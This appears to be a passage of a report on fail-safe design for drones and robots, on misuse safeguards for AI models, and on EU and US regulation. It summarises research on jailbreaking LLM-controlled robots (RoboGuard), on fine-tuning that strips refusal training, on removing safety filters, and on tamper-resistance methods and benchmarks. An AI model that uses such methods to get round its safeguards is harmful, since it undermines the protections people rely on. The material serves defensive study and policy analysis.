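Secure start-up can also interfere with recovery. If restarting takes two seconds and checking all the signatures takes another two, a drone that loses thrust at 50 metres will hit the ground in 3.2 seconds, before the checks finish. The computer can run the full check on the ground, and after a restart in flight it could load a small emergency program that it has already checked and stored in protected memory.

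Software updates create a similar conflict. A company that learns of a security hole wants to close it on every drone that day, but updates can introduce new faults, and the Pendleton crashes followed a faulty update. Installing the update on a few drones first reduces that risk but leaves the others exposed for longer. Engineers also like to keep the previous version on board in case the new one fails, but secure start-up often blocks old versions because an attacker could reinstall one with a known hole. One compromise is to let the drone go back one version until it has completed a set number of test flights on the new one, then block the old version permanently.

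## Keeping AI models from being repurposed

Anyone who obtains an AI model can make unlimited copies of it, whereas a stolen delivery drone is a single machine that can't be armed without parts and tools. The locks that protect a drone's hardware and start-up software don't protect a model, because the person holding the model file also controls the computer that runs it.

Even very large models are easy to copy. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model released in October 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive. Running the model takes far more expensive hardware, but people can rent that by the hour. A model that anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model.

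Changing a model also costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to build one. Training from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing, but fine-tuning can redirect a model with a short round of extra training on new examples. Sometimes a new instruction or a change to the software's objective is enough.

In the first widely known case, researchers changed the software's objective. A team led by Fabio Urbina at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk on misuse for a Swiss arms control conference. Its drug-discovery software proposed new molecules and penalised toxic ones. The team reversed that function so that the software rewarded toxicity. Within hours it had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The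 team made none of them, and the software only predicted their toxicity, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard a weapon would be to produce. But it does show that reversing the software's objective took little work. The researchers had spent decades on such software and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

Developers have four main defences, which differ in what they assume about the attacker:

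| Defence | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits by user | The weights stay secret, and no equally capable model is freely available | Vetting and monitoring, and delays for lawful users |
| Refusal training and filters | The attacker can't change the model or the software around it | Some harmless requests refused |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | The attacker can't easily supply what is missing | Lawful experts lose the same knowledge |
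| Training that makes later modification harder | The attacker's methods resemble those the developer practised against | Extra computing, often lower general ability |

### Deciding who gets which model

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. It can then watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights. Urbina's team recommended this kind of access for drug-discovery models.

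Access can also vary by customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This addresses a problem with dual-use knowledge, since a hospital's security team may need to ask the same questions as the criminals it defends against. But the vetting covers organisations, and an approved one can still have a dishonest employee, or someone could steal a password.

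Some developers have instead vetted applicants once and then sent them the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta tried this with its Llama model, which soon leaked onto a file-sharing network. Licences that forbid harmful uses are similarly weak, because they restrain only people who obey them or whom the developer can find and sue. Export controls on AI chips make it harder to train a large model, but do much less to stop someone adapting an existing one.

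Even perfect secrecy protects a model only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only several months. Limiting access to a leading model therefore mostly delays misuse, but the delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the model can find.

### Refusals and filters

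Most chatbots have had refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. Many also have filters, separate programs that scan requests or answers and block dangerous ones, much as a run-time monitor blocks an accidental bad command. Both cost much less than training the model, and they stop many casual attempts at misuse.

A safety filter is a separate piece of code, so an attacker who has the software can remove it. Henderson and colleagues cite an online tutorial on removing an image generator's safety filter "in 5 seconds". Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so removing it takes slightly more work. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that refusal training breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

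Refusal training probably breaks down so quickly because it changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A delivery company that adapted an open-weight chatbot to its own customer records could weaken the safeguards in the same way, so it should repeat the safety tests after every such change.

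### Checking what a robot is told to do

Refusals matter more when a language model controls a machine. Dong and colleagues found that papers on robots operated by general-purpose AI agents rose from about 1 per cent of robotics papers in early 2026 to 4.5 per cent in October. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of such robots, including commercial ones, and made the robots behave dangerously.

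Text filters are poorly suited to this problem because whether an instruction is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings. "Go to the end of the corridor" is harmless unless the robot would block a fire exit there. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against a map of its surroundings.

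RoboGuard works in two stages. A separate language model receives the designer's general rules, a description of the robot's abilities and the current map, with its people and objects. It never receives the user's instructions, so an attacker can't talk it round. It reasons through each general rule and writes a precise version for that place, such as "never enter region 2". The software then joins these into a single condition:

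$$\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the precise version of rule $i$, and $\wedge$ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every rule. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. In the second stage, an ordinary program steps through the proposed plan and tests it against the condition. The robot carries out the plan if it passes; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that complies.

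Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always enforces the rules it receives. As with Simplex, the proof covers only part of the system. The robot's safety also depends on the language model writing the right rules, and the failures in the tests came from that step. In some scenes, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

The researchers gave RoboGuard three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. They then tried to make a simulated robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone. They tested each attack in 210 trials across indoor and outdoor scenes.

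| Attempt | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to RoboGuard, inner workings hidden | – | 2.5% |
| Attack adapted with full view of its inner workings | – | 5.2% |

The robot still completed every harmless task, but there were only ten kinds, so the test would probably not detect a guard that blocks one useful task in fifty. In the office scenes, removing the step-by-step reasoning about the rules raised the attacks' success rate from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

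On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests under an attack that succeeded every time without it. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in twelve. One of these trials shows why the map has to be current. The researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. At first the map contained nobody, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a rule that stopped the robot from driving at them.

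A 5.2 per cent success rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once about two times in three. Suspending the user after three blocked plans would cut that chance to about 15 per cent. Checking plans outside the model makes this possible because it leaves the operator a record of each blocked plan.

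RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It can't protect a person the robot's camera misses, so an attacker could target the camera instead of the language model. The design assumes that an attacker can only give the robot instructions. An owner who controls the robot's computer could delete RoboGuard, as with any other filter. Protection against that owner has to be in the model itself.

### Models that resist retraining

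Henderson and colleagues proposed training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task. They called the result a self-destructing model, although nothing is destroyed. The aim is to make the attacker's head start disappear, so that adapting the model is no easier than starting from scratch. They measure the head start as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big)$$

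where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\theta_{\text{random}}$ is a set of random weights, and $D_n$ is the attacker's $n$ training examples. $M$ is performance on the harmful task after retraining with method $f$, and the attacker picks the best method in each case. An ideal self-destructing model has a head start of zero or less.

The training is a game between two loops. The inner loop plays the attacker and retrains a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop plays the defender and adjusts the original weights so that this retraining fails, while the model stays good at its proper job:

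$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a task, and $\theta_k$ is the weights after $k$ steps of the simulated attack. The minus sign means that the defender wants the attacker's error to be large. Unlike ordinary safety training, this objective also covers how the model would behave after someone tampered with it.

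Maximising the error is not enough on a yes-or-no question, because an attacker can get the right answers by reversing those of a model that is always wrong. Henderson and colleagues therefore gave the simulated attacker a correction step that undoes reversed answers.

They ran a small test with a miniature language model and a set of professional biographies. The goal was a model that could identify a person's profession but not their gender. After the special training, an attacker who tried 50 retraining set-ups did no better at identifying gender than with a random model. Simulating 16 steps of retraining was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method that didn't simulate retraining had no effect.

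Tamirisa and colleagues extended the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with eight billion parameters. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then hardens it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average result over many simulated attacks, the second penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between them. The main change is in $L_{\text{TR}}$. When the team maximised the attacker's error, as before, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of retraining, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When the team instead trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words, the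 attacker made little progress at any point.

The team then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Subject | No defence | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
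|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These are large improvements, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. TAR was also much weaker at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that some fine-tuning attacks still worked, particularly those unlike the simulated attacks.

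### What independent tests found

Other researchers have had less success with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, citing two earlier evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They report that others could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps or fewer.

In TamperBench, the broadest test so far, Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For each combination of attack and model, they searched for the most damaging settings, as a real attacker would, but counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

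Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the published TAR model got about 18 per cent on the general knowledge test, against 45 per cent for the same model without TAR. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When the researchers applied TAR to three models, it lowered one model's average score from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to the other two. Most of these models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

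TamperBench measures whether a model answers harmful requests, while TAR's best results were on hiding knowledge, so these results don't flatly contradict the original ones. The search for the worst settings probably explains much of the difference. A defender can train against only a sample of attacks, so an attacker can look for others outside that sample.

Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with little harmful data, and tuned the defences against it, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences tuned this way could help with accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but they were largely ineffective against the full attack.

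### Leaving the dangerous material out

All these methods are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology at all, by removing text on it from the training data and then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computing, so the researchers' filter has two stages. A simple word search flags any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90 per cent of documents pass this stage. A small language model then checks the flagged documents and selects which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

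A model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the standard test of biological knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored no better than chance on another version of the test, in which they never saw the options side by side. They showed no visible loss of general knowledge.

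The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much as the earlier defences withstood. This protection probably lasts longer because the attacker has to add the knowledge to the model instead of recovering knowledge that is already there.

But 10,000 steps is a modest attack. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could afford far more, and nobody has shown how much the models would withstand. The test questions also measure background knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to make a weapon.

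An attacker can supply the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Another defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

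This weakness is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everybody and give vetted biologists a version connected to a database of the missing material. Stealing the weights would then not be enough to get the knowledge, whereas a model that had only learned to refuse would still contain it.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. It then compared several models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

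| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but they cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model was still a far better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous one.

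The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. First, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking is harder to separate from useful skills than facts about viruses are. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills needed to exploit them, and Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to excel at programming.

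The published weights could also exceed the 81 per cent if an attacker fine-tuned them on hacking material to recover some of what the cuts took away. Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, including a figure that makes its own precaution look weak.

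### The case for open weights

If nobody can reliably protect a model after release, withholding it would avoid that problem but give up the large benefits of open weights. They lower costs and let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A drone with a small open-weight model on board can keep using it when the radio link fails. Open weights also stop a few companies from deciding who may use the technology and on what terms.

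Open-weight models matter for safety research too. Tamirisa, O'Brien, Hossain and their colleagues all needed full access to a model's weights, and outsiders could check TAR only because its developers had published the model. Researchers who can only send questions to a company's server can't test what happens when someone retrains the model, which they would need to know if the weights leaked.

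The main argument against releasing a model openly is that the release is permanent. If a drone's software turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer can ground the fleet and send out a fix. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, even if someone finds a new way to misuse it a year later.

Defenders of a release often argue that it adds little if a similar model is already available. Moonshot could say this about K3.1 Pro, since DeepSeek's model did better on the hacking test. The argument is fair for a single release, because an attacker would pick the other model. But if every developer relies on this argument, each release becomes the excuse for the next, and the hacking ability of free models keeps rising without anyone deciding that it should.

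The case for publishing a model's weights is therefore strongest when even its worst uses, after deliberate tampering, would do limited harm. This is true of most small models and many specialised ones. Developers of the most capable models could at least let outsiders try to strip the safeguards before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left at most 12 days for anyone to find problems that would justify a delay.

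## Testing fail-safe behaviour and requiring it by law

A fallback runs only when something has gone wrong, which makes it hard to test. A delivery drone may fly for months without losing a propeller, so its emergency landing could be used for the first time over a residential area. To test it sooner, engineers have to cause failures deliberately.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault into a system to see how it responds. Amazon does this by using software to stop one of an MK30 drone's motors in flight. Tsai and Hariri did it in a simulator by altering a driving planner's commands.

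Engineers can inject much the same fault at several levels. To test a drone without its altitude sensor, they can change a number in the software, unplug the sensor on a workbench, or tape over it on a real aircraft. Changing a number is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't reproduce all the effects of a real failure. For example, a software command that stops a motor leaves the propeller intact, whereas a broken blade shakes the airframe and may hit another rotor.

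The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. An MK30 that loses a motor in cruise has about 60 metres in which to recover, but only 4 metres if the motor fails while it is dropping a parcel. Twenty kinds of fault, ten phases of flight and five wind speeds make 1,000 cases, even without combining two faults, and simulation is the only practical way to cover so many.

Engineers can then stage a sample of those cases on real aircraft to check the simulator's accuracy. Strack van Schijndel and colleagues did this kind of test when their quadrotor threw off 26 propellers. Such tests are expensive and can be dangerous. Two Amazon drones with deliberately stopped motors collided over Pendleton during one.

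Data from ordinary service has a realistic mix of faults, but few of them. It is also easy to collect badly, because an operator has to record every time a fallback starts, including the times that don't end in a crash.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fallback fails with probability $p$ each time it activates. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually report the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

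$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With no failures in 300 activations, the upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A single failure makes the demonstration much longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Activations needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
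|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

If a drone needs its emergency landing once in 1,000 flights, observing 300 activations takes 300,000 flights. Amazon's fleet, at nearly 6,000 flights a day, would need about 50 days. A new company with 200 flights a day would need about four years, so it has to test its emergency landing mostly by injecting faults.

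The same rule works for accident rates, with flight hours in place of trials. A fleet must fly three million hours without an accident to show that its rate is below one per million hours. At 1,000 hours a day, that would take just over eight years.

Engineers can shorten this by splitting the accident rate into two parts that are easier to measure:

$$\lambda_{\text{accident}} = \lambda_{\text{fault}} \times p_{\text{fallback}}$$

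Here $\lambda_{\text{fault}}$ is how often a dangerous fault occurs and $p_{\text{fallback}}$ is the chance that the fallback then fails. If the fleet has 20 such faults in 300,000 hours, the upper bound on the fault rate is just under one per 10,000 hours. If the fallback also works in all 300 tests with injected faults, the product of the two upper bounds is about one accident per million hours. Reaching this result takes ten months instead of eight years. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence that both hold is closer to 90 per cent than 95.

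However, the shortcut counts only accidents that begin with a recognised fault, which is a serious limitation. Amazon could find no fault in the two MK30s that hit a crane in Arizona, and a landing network that mistakes a child for grass has no recognised fault either.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If engineers spread 300 successes evenly over 30 kinds of fault, the ten successes for each kind leave an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate for that kind. The 1 per cent bound applies to the mixture as a whole, and only if real faults occur in the same proportions.

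A failure-rate bound calculated from simulated trials applies only to the simulator. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations of their delivery robot without a failure, which by the $3/n$ rule puts the monitor's failure rate in simulation below 0.075 per cent. The real robot still left its one-metre limit 27 times. More simulated runs would have lowered the bound without making it more accurate for the real robot.

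### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. The faulty altitude readings behind the Pendleton crashes came from a software update, so the MK30's flight hours before the update, however many, were no evidence about the new code.

If a fleet flies 1,000 hours a day and gets an update every month, each version flies about 30,000 hours. Even with no accidents, that supports an upper bound of one accident per 10,000 hours, which is 100 times higher than one per million. The fleet could never establish the lower rate from its own flying record unless engineers had grounds for counting the hours from earlier versions.

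Fail-safe test results sometimes still apply after a software update. A correction to the delivery app shouldn't affect how the drone lands, and the backup controller in a Simplex design can stay unchanged while the main controller improves. It is harder to justify skipping new tests after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change every weight at once and nobody can identify a part of the behaviour that must have stayed the same.

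Releasing an update to a few drones first has limited value. If 5 per cent of the fleet flies the new version for a week, it collects 350 hours, which would reliably expose only faults that occur more than about once in 120 hours. Repeating the whole set of injected faults on every version before it flies is more useful, and computers can do most of that overnight.

### Safety cases

Since no single test settles the matter, engineers in several industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with an overall claim, breaks that into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Part of one for a delivery drone might look like this:

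| Claim | Evidence | Changes that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects a lost propeller within 130 milliseconds | Staged failures in wind | New motors or propellers, new detection software |
| It can fly home on five motors | Injected motor failures at full load | A heavier parcel, an older battery |
| It finds clear ground | Test images, trial landings | A retrained network, a new camera, snow |
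| Its motors stay off after landing | Injected false sensor readings | Any change to the landing detector |

The last column helps with updates. When engineers replace the camera, they can see that the claim about clear ground no longer has evidence behind it, while the claim about propellers still does. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, builds on this by asking for measurements in service that would reveal when a claim has stopped being true. For example, a run of landings closer to people than the safety case assumed could reveal a problem before anyone got hurt.

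A safety case can also be mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, and had missed the hazards that destroyed it. The remedy is to hire someone to challenge the safety case's argument. For the drone, a critic might ask whether the first claim still holds if the monitoring program has crashed.

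### IEEE 7009-2024

IEEE 7009-2024 is the only standard in this field with "fail-safe design" of autonomous systems in its title. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, meant for developers, users and regulators. Wallace, the working group's chair, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The standard is 45 pages long and free to read.

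When the project began in 2017, its brief promised procedures for certifying how well a system fails safely "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE's description of the published standard omits that promise but keeps the sentences on either side of it, and Wallace's introduction doesn't mention a scale either, so the working group seems to have dropped the idea. A single grade would have been hard to defend, since a drone may fail safely when a motor dies but not when it gets a false altitude reading. Without a grade, though, buyers can't use the standard to compare two products.

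Wallace also published the evidence base that the group drew on while writing the standard. It lists 505 sources, including 365 systematic reviews and 70 empirical studies, but Wallace warns that a listed source didn't necessarily influence the text. The group is working on an extension, which will probably deal with learning from accidents, since its search terms include "near miss" and "root cause analysis".

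IEEE 7009 is voluntary. A company has to follow it only if a contract or a law says so.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main technical requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their surroundings or from people. Providers may achieve this robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the law allows a fail-safe plan but does not require one.

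*Recital 75* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside set boundaries. This description fits a lift well, but it fits a hovering drone only if a controlled landing counts as an interruption.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets no reaction time or failure rate, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 specifies how many seconds a driver has to respond. One article could hardly set such figures for both lifts and hiring software, so the Act leaves the detail to European standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law.

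Those standards are late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules for stand-alone uses such as hiring move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the supporting material was ready, but the final text fixes them, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready. Until the standards are available, companies have to make do with guidance such as the section on redundancy and backup plans in the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

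Under the amendment, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new rules. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This is sensible for manufacturers with long production runs, but it gives them a reason to put off a major safety improvement, because that would bring the whole product under the Act.

### Why drones and robots fall outside it

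Article 15 doesn't bind delivery drones directly. The Act divides product laws into two lists, and its high-risk requirements apply in full only to products under Section A. Section B, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers unmanned aircraft and the approval of new cars. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them.

Aviation law is supposed to apply the requirements for high-risk AI to drones. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take those requirements "into account". This is weaker than a duty to make drones meet them, and it has no deadline.

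The amended definition of a safety component does at least cover the right parts of the drone. It includes any component whose purpose is to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. A run-time monitor meets the first criterion, and a network that picks a landing spot meets the second, even if its maker calls it a convenience feature.

Many of the rules that now apply to drones in Europe are older than the AI Act. Product rules from the European Union (2025) cover drones sold in standard classes. Drones in several of these classes must respond predictably when they lose their radio link and must protect that link against intruders. National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous drone, even if it complies with every requirement. The power to act against compliant drones is valuable for learned components, which can pass all their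 tests and still turn out to be unsafe. Heavy delivery drones mostly fall outside the standard classes, so their operators need an authorisation, usually based on a SORA assessment.

Factory robots were in Section A until the 2026 amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to Section B. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The move itself causes no delay, since Article 15 would have applied to AI in machinery from the same day. The wording is also firmer than it is for aviation, because the new rules must ensure that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected" and give a consistent level of protection.

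The Machinery Regulation has relevant duties of its own, which apply from 20 January 2027. Neither a fault in the control system's hardware or logic nor a failed wireless connection may create a hazard. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to cause a dangerous situation. For a warehouse robot, these duties are more specific than anything in Article 15.

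### Part 108 in the United States

Part 108 is the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Until it takes effect, companies need waivers or other individual approvals for such flights.

The August 2025 proposal would require operators to ensure radio coverage where they fly and to have procedures for when they lose it. Flights would be highly automated, with a coordinator who can step in, so a drone that loses its link would have to carry out the fallback by itself. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards that the FAA has accepted. Those standards would provide much of the technical detail about failures. ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance, is an existing example. Engineers can revise a standard faster than the government can revise a rule, but the companies that have to meet these standards would also help write them.

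Operators would have to control access to their launch sites and keep intruders out of their networks. The Transportation Security Administration would vet staff in certain roles.

None of this is in force, and the final version may differ from the proposal. Congress told the FAA to propose a rule by September 2024, but the agency was nearly 11 months late. It then had 16 months to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text had been with the White House's regulatory reviewers since 10 July, and in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the 7 December deadline passed without a rule.

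The drone industry's main complaint is the delay. AUVSI, its trade association, says operators have built their plans around the timetable Congress set. It wants a clear path for companies that already fly under waivers, and requirements proportionate to the risk. Delay is also bad for safety, because case-by-case approvals make it harder to hold every operator to one standard.

Private pilots object that the FAA's proposal would, in some circumstances, make a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position give way to a drone. There are exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilots' association AOPA wants to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which are based on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January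 2026, and a later GAO report found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

AOPA has the better argument. A pilot can hardly give way to a small drone that is almost invisible from a cockpit. A pilot whose transmitter fails in flight might also lose the right of way without knowing it, so the rule would work worst when equipment fails. Drones need sensors that can detect objects that transmit no signal anyway, as the crane in Arizona showed. Their cost is a real objection, particularly for small operators flying over empty farmland, where a lighter requirement might be reasonable.

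### Which rules cover misappropriation

Most of these laws deal with people who break into a system. Very few deal with a lawful owner who turns it to harm.

| Rule | Outsider who breaks in | Lawful owner or user with harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | No |
| Proposed Part 108 | Yes | Only employees, through vetting |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, including theft of the model | Yes, as part of managing large-scale risks |
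| AI Act, ban on AI sexual abuse images | No | Yes, for those images only |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its use. This does not cover a buyer who bolts a gun to a robot dog, because the buyer is not a third party and does not need to exploit a weakness. The Act also exempts AI made solely for military purposes, so it does little to restrain an army that buys drones in bulk.

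Language models get more attention. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, and protect the models from theft. But these duties cover only a few developers.

The most direct rule about misuse is new and very narrow. The European Union's adopted amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers every system intended for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The amendment's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training and filters.

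A legislature could write a similar rule for drones, requiring a company that sells a drone able to drop any object to show that it has taken reasonable steps against the obvious harmful uses. Manufacturers would object that the operator is responsible for a flight, as DJI argued when it gave up its geofences, and that farmers and rescue teams also need to drop things. The second objection is more serious, because a locked hatch makes a drone less useful to its honest owners, whereas an image generator loses nothing of value by refusing to make abuse images.

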